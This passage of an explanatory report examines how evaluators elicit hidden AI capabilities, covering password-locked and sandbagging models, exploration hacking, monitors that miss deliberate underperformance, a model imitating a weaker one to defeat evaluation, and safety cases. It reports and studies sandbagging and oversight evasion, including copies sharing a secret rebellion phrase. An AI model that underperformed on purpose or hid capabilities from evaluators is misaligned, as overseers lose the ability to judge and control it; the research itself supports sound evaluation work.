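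These models held back because the researchers had trained them to. But Jang and colleagues also found that some current frontier models, when they have enough information about their training, reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration. If an evaluator tries only reinforcement learning and sees no improvement, that is therefore not strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

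### Prompting against training

In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and his co-authors compared a wider range of methods on two kinds of locked model. One was an ordinary password-locked model. The other, which they called circuit-broken, was trained further so that its internal activity, and not just its words, differed when the password was absent. This was meant to make the lock harder to break.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, prompting could recover the hidden skill in both kinds of model. The prompting methods included showing the model solved examples and prefilling, which means writing the first few words of its answer. Steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, did not work on these questions. On programming problems, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse requests worked on the circuit-broken models. Jang and colleagues conclude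 that methods based on fine-tuning generally work best.

A later experiment complicates that ranking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tested both kinds of lock again, each on a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy each method reached.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
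|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

On the ordinary password-locked models, both prompting methods beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. Having too few examples to train on probably explains much of the gap. The study's main experiments used only four demonstrations, and its benchmarks are all multiple-choice, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations.

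Fine-tuning on so few examples also gives erratic results. In the same study, the researchers told the model Qwen3-32B to do badly on school science questions and then fine-tuned it several times. With four examples, it averaged 77% after fine-tuning, but the standard deviation between runs was 32 percentage points. With 16 examples, it averaged 92%, and the standard deviation fell to 1 point. An evaluator who fine-tuned once on four examples could easily have concluded that the model knew very little science.

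Evaluators with the necessary access should therefore try both prompting and training, repeat the training, and use the best procedure they find. They should confirm its score on questions they didn't use to choose it.

### Training during an audit

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a lock, but the blue team in the auditing contest run by Taylor and colleagues didn't. After its poor result without fine-tuning, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test it tried, the team took one correct solution written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging, before and after this phase.

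| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Under the contest's rules, a correct verdict was at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. Without training, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and falsely flagged all three harmless models. With training, it caught only the other sandbagger and falsely flagged two harmless models. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates, but the reasons for the mistakes are informative.

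The team failed to unlock Oak during the contest because only its hacking skills were hidden. The team ran out of time to train any model on a hacking exercise, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples instead and saw no improvement in hacking. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task, was much easier to unlock. Training it on one solved science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41.

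The team did not get to training Yew. Baobab is a more serious false alarm, because training on a single example raised its score on difficult science questions by 10 points even though it had no deliberately hidden capability. The small Llama model used as a trusted reference also gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The team kept whichever stage of training gave the highest evaluation score, so luck may account for part of these smaller gains.

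A score gain that wrongly suggests sandbagging can still be evidence that a capability can be elicited. Baobab's gain would be such evidence if it held on new questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples from the evaluation itself. Less direct training, which taught the models not to refuse harmful requests, improved none of their scores, although it had worked in earlier studies.

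Training also raised Oak's hacking score far more than its password had. Some of the extra gain may have come from ordinary mistakes that the example corrected, and some from new skill.

### Eliciting or teaching

The main objection to evidence from fine-tuning is that the training may have taught the model the capability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model learned from its training data that also helps it on new examples.

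The measure starts with the model's loss on each training example, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and grows as it finds the answer more surprising. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n for the number of examples, and L for the average loss on new examples once training is over. Then

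excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a set of questions, and both have identical copies of a model. The better the model predicts an answer, the shorter the message Alice needs, and the loss is the length of that message. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later messages get shorter. The sum of the losses is the total length of Alice's messages. Subtracting nL removes the length she would still need to send n new answers after training. The remainder is the information the model absorbed and can use elsewhere.

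Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on five examples, with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 nats, and its final loss on new examples is 0.2. Subtracting 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 from the total loss of 3.9 gives an excess description length of 2.9 nats, or about 4 bits, which is enough to pick one option out of 16. That would hardly be enough to teach a model to program, but it could be enough to select one of several familiar ways of responding.

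Now suppose training takes 1,000 examples and the loss on them averages 0.8 nats above the final loss. The excess description length is 800 nats, or about 1,150 bits. The model has absorbed far more from the data, so it is more likely that the training taught it something.

If the answers in the training data are random, a model can memorise all of them and still do no better on new examples. Its expected excess description length is then zero, however much effort the memorising took.

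Experiments in *Bits That Count* suggest that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little to teach a model a subject like chemistry, so most of the skill must have been in the model before training.

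### Why there is no sharp boundary

Training that supplies little information can still teach a model something new. Teaching it an arbitrary fact with 16 equally likely answers takes four bits, the same as in the five-example case. If that fact is all the model lacks for a dangerous task, teaching it the fact gives it the capability.

A large total doesn't prove that training taught the model the capability either. A model that already knows the answers may have high early losses while it learns to present them in the required format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The total also depends on the training method. For example, two learning rates can give different totals on the same data.

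The measure also averages over all the test questions. A new rule that saves one bit on each question it applies to, but applies to only 1% of them, improves the average by just 0.01 bits per question. Training could therefore teach a rare and dangerous skill while barely changing the average.

The number of examples is also hard to interpret on its own. A team that trains on 30 examples might be inefficiently drawing out a skill the model already has, or teaching it a new skill with few components. If a task has 10 equally common components and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see them all. With 100 components, it takes about 519. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of simplified setup to explain why, during teaching, each further example can help more than the last for a while, as the model fills its last gaps.

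Evaluators can report the number of training examples, the excess description length and the training method, and compare them with those for skills they know the model has or lacks. Whether training unlocked a skill or added it matters most for a customer who can only write prompts, because prompts may be unable to elicit an added skill from the original model.

### What training has to get right

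If training doesn't raise the score, the evaluator needs to know whether it would have worked on a model with the capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which fine-tuning should remove underperformance:

- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back gives it a lower reward or a higher loss during training.
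- Training then removes the behaviour well enough that it doesn't return on the test.

The first condition can fail by chance when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, randomly chooses five for training, and keeps the rest for testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is left out of training. If it holds back on two, the chance that both are left out is 22%, and for three it is 8%. The condition failed for Oak because the blue team's training examples didn't include the one kind of task on which it held back.

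If a model hides a capability by deliberately underperforming on many tasks, training it on any of them may undo the behaviour, as happened with Cedar. Underperforming on only a few tasks makes this less likely, but the unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses may reveal that the model is holding back. This pattern is harder to notice for unfamiliar skills, since evaluators don't know what score to expect.

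The second condition depends on people's ability to demonstrate or grade good work. A model that imitates a mediocre demonstration may get a low loss without showing its best, and people who can't tell excellent work from adequate work will reward both. They can partly compensate by spending longer than the model does, for example by taking a week to assess something it produced in five minutes. Even expert demonstrations may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to work like the experts might replace a strategy that suits it better.

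The third condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. Holding back on one task in a thousand hardly affects a model's average loss, so training may leave the habit in place, even though that task could be the dangerous one. A model might also distinguish demonstrations from its own writing, imitate the demonstrations faithfully, and still hold back when it writes on its own. One proposed remedy is to switch between passages by people and passages by the model at irregular intervals, so the model can't predict which comes next.

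Evaluators can test their training procedure on a password-locked model first. Redwood Research considers a few varied tests of this kind fairly strong evidence that the procedure works, if there is also a good theoretical reason to expect it to. But whoever builds the lock can hide only skills they already know how to elicit, so the tests can't show whether the procedure would bring out a skill that nobody has ever seen the model use.

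### Tasks that people can check but not do

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) ranks evaluations by what they assume about a model that may hide its abilities. Testing without training on the task assumes that the model isn't gaming the test. Reinforcement learning assumes that it isn't exploration hacking. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same source as the test questions assumes only that the model isn't gradient hacking, or arranging its own thinking so that training fails to change it. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such fine-tuning until models are well beyond human ability. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures, such as poor demonstrations and training that needs more examples than anyone can collect.

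Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody who can do the task, and some dangerous capabilities may be beyond anyone available. Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, asks whether being able to check the result is enough. His hypothesis is that existing training techniques can nearly always get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and not wildly superhuman, and people can tell whether it has succeeded. His example, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that the evaluators don't know how to hack. Only somebody who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen, so the evaluators can recognise a success without knowing how to achieve one.

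One argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, and training can reward any change that brings it out. Shulman contrasts this with a spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good work to keep his job and still pass on secrets, because nobody was adjusting his brain after each thing he did.

Evaluators may have no successful attempt to reward. If the model only ever shows failed attempts to hack the computer, evaluators who don't know what a successful attempt involves can't train it towards one. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do and so demonstrate. A model might still find sandbagging too risky on other tasks, because it can't be sure which ones people can demonstrate. But Carlsmith notes that this uncertainty, rather than the power of the training, would then be preventing the sandbagging. He is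 unsure whether the main hypothesis is true.

A reply posted under *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* describes a likely exception to the hypothesis. Suppose copies of a model share a secret phrase that signals the start of a rebellion. Evaluators could check a candidate phrase by giving it to another copy and seeing whether that copy misbehaves. But the model can keep the phrase secret by making the probability that it writes the phrase negligible, and training will then never have a correct answer to reward.

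The experiments by Jang and colleagues support the weaker hypothesis. Reinforcement learning failed to unlock the strongly locked model, even though programming tests are easy to check, but fine-tuning on correct examples succeeded. This doesn't refute the main hypothesis, because fine-tuning on examples is also an existing technique. A harder test would be a task that neither people nor any other available model can demonstrate. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* expresses high uncertainty about how difficult sandbagging is to prevent, and predicts that training will remove it easily in some domains and hardly at all in others.

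The hypothesis also needs a definition of "can do" that doesn't depend on training. If a model counts as able to do a task only when training on a few examples would get it to do the task, the hypothesis is close to true by definition whenever people have those examples.

### Who could repeat it

If fine-tuning raises a score to the threshold, people with the weights, enough computing power and similar examples can elicit the capability. The main obstacle can be getting similar examples. The blue team's examples came from a stronger model, and an evaluation of weapons-related skills might use examples written by specialists. A novice may have access to neither source. But if one solved example unlocks a whole class of problems, an actor who can find or buy that example can use the model to solve the rest.

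Someone who buys fine-tuning as a service is in a weaker position, because the provider can inspect the training data and refuse to use it.

Carlsmith points out that sandbagging matters less when the worry is misuse by other people. If evaluators are about as good as those people at eliciting a model's capabilities, their results should be accurate for judging misuse risk, even if sandbagging conceals some capabilities from everyone.

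If fine-tuning elicits a capability, that suggests, but does not prove, that a customer who can only send prompts could elicit it too. The training may have taught the model the skill, or every prompt that works may have to include a password the customer could never guess.

The suggestion is stronger if the training needed very little information and also improved related tasks that weren't among the examples. Evaluators can test it by putting the training examples into the original model's prompt. If the score reaches the threshold, they have a method that an ordinary customer could use, as long as the safeguards don't block it. If it doesn't, they still have a method for people who can train the model. The training result is then a reason to keep looking for a method that works by prompting alone, but it doesn't show that one exists.

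## What a search that finds nothing supports

Sometimes prompting, tools, repeated sampling and fine-tuning all fail to elicit a dangerous capability. How strongly this suggests that the capability can't be elicited depends on the power of the search, which is the chance that it would have found an elicitable capability.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a stated actor could elicit the capability. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would have an elicitable capability and 700 wouldn't. A search with 80% power finds the capability in 240 of the 300 and misses it in 60. It also finds nothing in the other 700, so 60 of the 760 failed searches, or about 8%, are misses. A search with 30% power misses 210, so 210 of its 910 failed searches, or about 23%, are misses. Finding nothing therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate from 30% to about 8% after the more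 powerful search, but only to about 23% after the weaker one.

In general, a prior probability π and a power w leave a probability of

π(1 − w) / (1 − πw).

Lowering the probability from 30% to below 1% takes a search with a power of almost 98%. Two independent searches with 80% power each would lower it to 1.7%. But two searches by the same team are rarely independent. Suppose the team's method always finds four out of five equally common kinds of capability and never finds the fifth. Its power is 80%, but a second search would miss the same kind, so the probability would stay at 8%.

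The calculation assumes that the search never reports a capability that isn't elicitable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rule that allows for false alarms. A failed search multiplies the odds that the capability is elicitable by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the power of the search and q₀ is the chance of an apparent success on a model without the capability. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a failed search lowers the probability from 30% to 4.5%. If q₀ is 85%, perhaps because the graders accept anything that looks technical, the probability falls only to 22%.

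Kaur also warns against counting prompts as separate searches. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Prompts written from a shared template overlap too. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 150 independent ones. Even 520 independent prompts can easily miss a rare behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 would elicit it, there is a 95% chance that all 520 fail. After 520 independent failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 174 prompts of that kind would work, but this limit doesn't cover other kinds of prompts that an attacker could use.

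### Measuring power with planted capabilities

One way to measure a search's power is to have another team plant hidden capabilities in some models, as in the password-locked experiments, and count how many the evaluators find. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report the share found.

Evaluators need to plant a fairly large number of capabilities to estimate the detection rate precisely. If they find 16 of 20, the estimated rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. With a prior of 30% that a model has the capability, the probability after a search finds nothing could then be anywhere from about 2.5% to 16%. Taylor and colleagues give no detection rate for their auditing contest because it used ten models, counting a practice round, and a single blue team.

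The result also depends on how the other team plants the capability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. These are propensities, not capabilities, but finding them is a similar problem. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour. With the best tools, it succeeded in 58% of runs overall. The rate was about 85% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and works out at about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. An evaluator who used only the document-trained models as a control would believe that a failed search lowers a 30% probability of a hidden behaviour to 6%. Using only the conversation-trained models would give 23%.

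Some tools in that study produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent, because the agent underused them or couldn't separate the useful output from noise. Evaluators should therefore measure the power of the whole search, including the people or agents running it.

Planted capabilities could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained underperformance directly into the models, which left no written reasoning about it for the blue team to read. A model that decided to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to resist elicitation, which a password lock can't do. The skill of the planting also matters, since models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers were harder to catch than models that had learned from instructions to do badly.

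Many natural elicitation gaps don't involve hiding. GPT-4 Turbo had no password lock when it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error in software) in a security benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A team that could remove any password lock might still not have thought of that scaffold. To test more directly whether a search would find such gaps, researchers could use older models whose abilities people discovered late, and evaluators who don't know the method that revealed them.

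### The case that evaluations give no upper bound

The GPT-4 Turbo example comes from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the current kind won't change this. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn failure into success. A model may also learn from material in its prompt, so one that fails at every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills while attempting it.

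No finite search rules out every future method of eliciting a capability, but a failed search can still be strong evidence that the capability is absent, depending on the search. If a search has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the capability if it is there, then finding nothing cuts the odds that it is there to a fifth of what they were, even if nobody can show that the search was optimal. The 80% is hard to justify, because evaluators can measure power against known kinds of failure but not against a method that nobody has invented yet.

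Barnett and Thiergart, like Carlsmith, make an exception for misuse, where in principle it is enough for evaluators to be better at elicitation than the attackers. A misaligned model acting alone, however, might use abilities that no human knows how to elicit.

### Partitions

Ahmed Mahran's argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026) would apply even if evaluators had tried every possible prompt. Mahran treats both models and evaluators as agents that can tell some inputs apart but not others. An agent's partition divides all inputs into groups, and the agent can't tell apart the inputs within a group. Mahran assumes that an input affects an agent's reply only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must give the same reply to every input in a group.

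Agent B is at least as discerning as agent A if B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can. Capability requires discernment, because if two inputs need different answers, a model that can't tell them apart will get at least one wrong. But discernment isn't enough for capability, since a program that copies its input back responds differently to every input without understanding any of them.

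Take four computer programs. Programs 1 and 2 run, and 3 and 4 crash. Programs 2 and 4 also contain a security flaw. The evaluator can see whether a program runs but can't spot security flaws, so the evaluator's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}. The test asks whether each program runs, and three models take it:

| Program | Discerning model: {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | Evaluator's peer: {1, 2}, {3, 4} | Coarse model: {1, 2, 3, 4} |
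|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (runs, secure) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 2 (runs, flawed) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 3 (crashes, secure) | Crashes | Crashes | Runs |
| 4 (crashes, flawed) | Crashes | Crashes | Runs |

The coarse model can't perceive the differences between the four programs, so it has to give one answer for all of them and can't avoid failing. The discerning model can spot security flaws, but it can easily ignore them. It gives the same answers as the peer, so its answers don't reveal that ability.

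Suppose another model has the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4}. It spots every security flaw but can't tell whether a program runs, so it also fails the test. Failure therefore shows that a model lacks some ability, but not that it is weak in general. An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse two honest models, this one and the coarse one, and would clear the discerning model even if it was hiding its skill.

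A better evaluator helps only partly. Suppose the new evaluator can spot security flaws and asks about them. A discerning model can now prove its skill if it cooperates, but it can also answer "no flaw" every time, as a less discerning peer might because it can't see flaws. Mahran proves that any model can reproduce the behaviour of a less discerning one, and that if the copy is exact, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell the two apart.

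### What survives when the imitation is imperfect

The proof depends on three conditions that may not hold for a real model:

- **The imitation is exact.** The model has to know how a weaker model would answer each question, including which mistakes it would make.
- **The model can compute it.** Mahran proves that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists, not that a given model's weights can carry it out.
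- **Behaviour is the only evidence.** Fine-tuning and added noise change the model, so the proof doesn't cover what evaluators learn from them. It also doesn't cover a system log that the model can't alter.

Nor does it give any reason to think that a model would choose to imitate a weaker one.

If a model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, evaluators can detect it only on questions where the two models' answers visibly differ. If they differ on 1% of questions, a random set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such question. But evaluators would also have to know what the weaker model would have said, and they usually have no such model to consult. Without it, a strange answer could also come from a weak model that happens to behave strangely. Mahran argues that evaluators can infer concealment from behaviour only by assuming something about how honest agents behave.

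The experiments so far suggest that current imitation is far from exact. In one that Mahran discusses, researchers told models to underperform while another model monitored their written reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score, but it missed 16% to 36% of them when the models knew about it, compared with 2% to 6% when they didn't.

The impossibility proof implies a limit on the search's power. If h is the chance that a model with the capability would hide it well enough to defeat the search, the power can't exceed 1 − h. Suppose h is 20% and the prior is 30%. Even if the search always succeeds on cooperative models, finding nothing can't lower the probability that the model has the capability below about 8%. If h is 5%, it can't lower that probability below about 2%. Asking the same model more or harder questions won't change this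 limit if the model can imitate a weaker one on those questions as well. Evaluators need either evidence about whether the model is inclined or able to hide capabilities, or methods that change the model.

### Bounds for a named actor

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, proposes checking whether evaluators are better at elicitation than likely attackers by comparing those attackers with the red team, the people who try to elicit the capability. In his example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely terrorists and are probably more skilled individually, so if they fail to elicit the capability, the terrorists will probably fail too.

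This comparison can set a minimum power for the search without any planted capabilities. A capability is elicitable by an actor if the actor would more likely than not find a working procedure. A red team that at least matches the actor in skill, access, budget and time therefore has a power of more than 50%, and its failure lowers a 30% prior that the capability is elicitable to less than 18%. If five such teams failed independently, the probability would be about 1%, though real teams read the same papers and tend to miss the same things.

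The red team has to match the whole pool of attackers, not just a typical one, as in Clymer's example. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of finding a working procedure, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. The team also needs enough time. Five evaluators working for one week put in a little over one person-month, whereas the adversary in the EU code, ten professionals with several months, has at least 30.

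Clymer doesn't think a red team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing better methods. He proposes treating the deployment as fixed for a period, testing it under those conditions, and testing again when methods or conditions change. The red team can read new research as soon as the terrorists can, so it keeps its advantage over them. This works only if the developer keeps the weights secure and can respond when the red team succeeds in a new test.

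In *Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They think evaluators may be able to justify a claim that they have adequately elicited capabilities for misuse if they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while the public can use it only through a monitored API. They disagree with Clymer mainly about practice. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or under-elicit the model. They also doubt that evaluators can match a state's skills, which are secret, and note that experts believe determined states could steal the weights of leading models. Evaluators lose most of their advantage once attackers have the weights.

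### The 2024 cyber safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could base one on inability, the claim that a model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. The argument goes from a broad claim to specific test results:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, from either conventional or novel attacks. Developers watch for novel attacks after release, since they can't list them in advance.
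2. For conventional attacks, the developer names the most worrying combinations of actor, method and target. One is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, could find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. Evaluators choose proxy tasks that need the same skills, such as exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. They estimate what score an apprentice would get.
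4. The model, or a non-expert using it, scores below that level.
5. The low score isn't due to poor elicitation or sandbagging.

Developers concentrate on the easiest attacks because they expect that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is reasonable for people, but a model can fail at easy tasks and still do harder ones. The harmless model Maple, for example, answered most reasoning questions correctly but lost nearly every game of tic-tac-toe.

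The last step is the weakest because Goemans and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation. A scaffold that nobody has invented yet doesn't fit well under either. They suggest fine-tuning as evidence that elicitation was adequate, but acknowledge that a state might have better training data, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and that people who find better methods may keep them secret. To address both problems, they propose setting thresholds cautiously enough to leave a margin for some improvement after the evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% suggests how large that margin might have to be.

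Goemans and colleagues also assume, without support, that they have checked every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. Small doubts like this add up. If an argument depends on six independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, but suggest that future work assign probabilities to them.

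### How developers have argued inability since

Later safety cases often argue indirectly that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it lacks a skill that capability requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies this argument to manipulation. Direct tests of manipulation are expensive because realistic ones need human participants, so evaluators could instead show that a model is poor at strategic planning or at understanding what other people believe. Whether they test directly or indirectly, evaluators have to rule out sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

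Google DeepMind published an indirect safety argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini doesn't have both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the argument. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the tests were moderate evidence that the model does badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the skills in deployment. They also noted that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

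An indirect argument infers that a model can't cause some harm because it lacks a skill the harm requires. The argument fails if the harm can happen without that skill, however good the tests of the skill are. Stealth, for example, may not be necessary, since software failures have caused major damage without it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

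*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies mostly on control, meaning oversight and other safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model could cause it. The paper gives strong reasons to drop the inability argument, that the model can't cause the harm, altogether. Control also has an unsolved problem, since an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond.

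Developers have also become less definite about capabilities in their own announcements. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below "Critical" for cyber capabilities, but then announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI (2026) later released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. A developer that acts whenever it can't exclude a capability needs to prove an upper bound only if it wants to avoid acting.

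Anthropic still makes negative judgements. In June 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because the model was comparable to Mythos 5 and not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. A comparison with an earlier model carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. The comparison with staff may be stronger evidence, since researchers who use a model every day have good reason to get the most out of it.

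Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Models that recognise tests

Real work also looks less like a test to the model, which matters because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

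A model has to recognise a test before it can hide a capability only from evaluators, though it may recognise the test without underperforming on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability, and a search has 80% power if the model cooperates and none if it hides the capability. If a capable model were certain to cooperate, a failed search would lower the 30% to 8%. With a 10% chance that a capable model would hide the capability, the figure is 11%, and with a 50% chance it is 20%. "Modest" effects of test recognition on performance would therefore weaken the evidence only slightly, while large effects would remove most of its value.

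Kaur points out that measurements of a search's power can also be distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the models with planted capabilities don't react to being tested and the real model does, evaluators will find the planted capabilities more easily and overestimate their chance of finding a real one.

The comparison between a red team and attackers has a similar weakness, because it is valid only if the model responds to both in the same way. If a model underperforms only when it detects a test, a beginner with a genuine request might get help that a hundred expert testers didn't. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and realistic tasks, studying records of real use, and fine-tuning the model on solved examples.

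### Negative statements that evidence can support

Whether a negative statement is supportable depends on the actor, the access and the period it covers.

| Statement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' procedures did not reach the threshold on these tasks | A record of the search |
| Beginners using the monitored API probably won't reach it in the next six months | A red team that outmatches the whole pool of beginners, good reason to think the model treats both groups alike, and new tests when methods improve |
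| A state with stolen weights won't reach it this year | A red team that matches the state's secret skills and data, which evaluators can rarely show |
| The model lacks the capability | A powerful search, plus evidence that the model isn't hiding the capability; this falls short of proof |
| Nobody will ever elicit it | Nothing that evaluators can obtain by testing |

The statement about beginners is often the most useful one evaluators can hope to support. Its six-month period is a guess about how long the comparison will hold, and a new scaffold could invalidate it within a week. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model doesn't reach the alert threshold for a critical capability level, models developed before the next regular test won't reach that level either. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are trying to improve many of the skills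 in question. They want a safety case to state which observations would make it invalid.

Judgements about risk can change quickly too. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. After a change like this, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the weights are public, the developer can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

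## How to word the finding and when to act on it

When a search finds nothing, a developer may report that "the model does not have capability X". A reader can't tell from this who tried, how hard they tried, or what score would have counted as success. To be usable, a finding needs to name the actor, their access, their budget, the threshold, the evidence, the evaluators' confidence, and what the evaluators didn't try.

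Suppose evaluators test a model, M, on 40 simulated network attacks. Junior professionals complete about half of them, so the evaluators set the threshold at 20. The wording of their finding should depend on the test results.

### Wording five findings

If an ordinary procedure reaches the threshold, they can write:

> We are more than 95% sure that a programmer with $500 and API access to M without its safeguards can get it to complete at least half of these attacks. With a public scaffold and $10 of computing per attack, M completed 30 of 40 (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 87%). We did not test M with its safeguards on or against networks with active defenders.

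If M reaches the threshold only after training, the finding should cover only people who can train it:

> An engineer with M's weights, 30 solved exercises and $2,000 of computing can get M to complete at least half of these attacks. After fine-tuning on 30 solved exercises, M completed 32 of 40 new ones (80%, interval 64% to 91%). Its best score without fine-tuning was 6. We are about 95% sure that a team with similar examples would get a similar result. We did not try putting the examples in the prompt, so we don't know what a customer who can only send prompts could do.

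Sometimes the evaluators run out of time with the score just short of the threshold:

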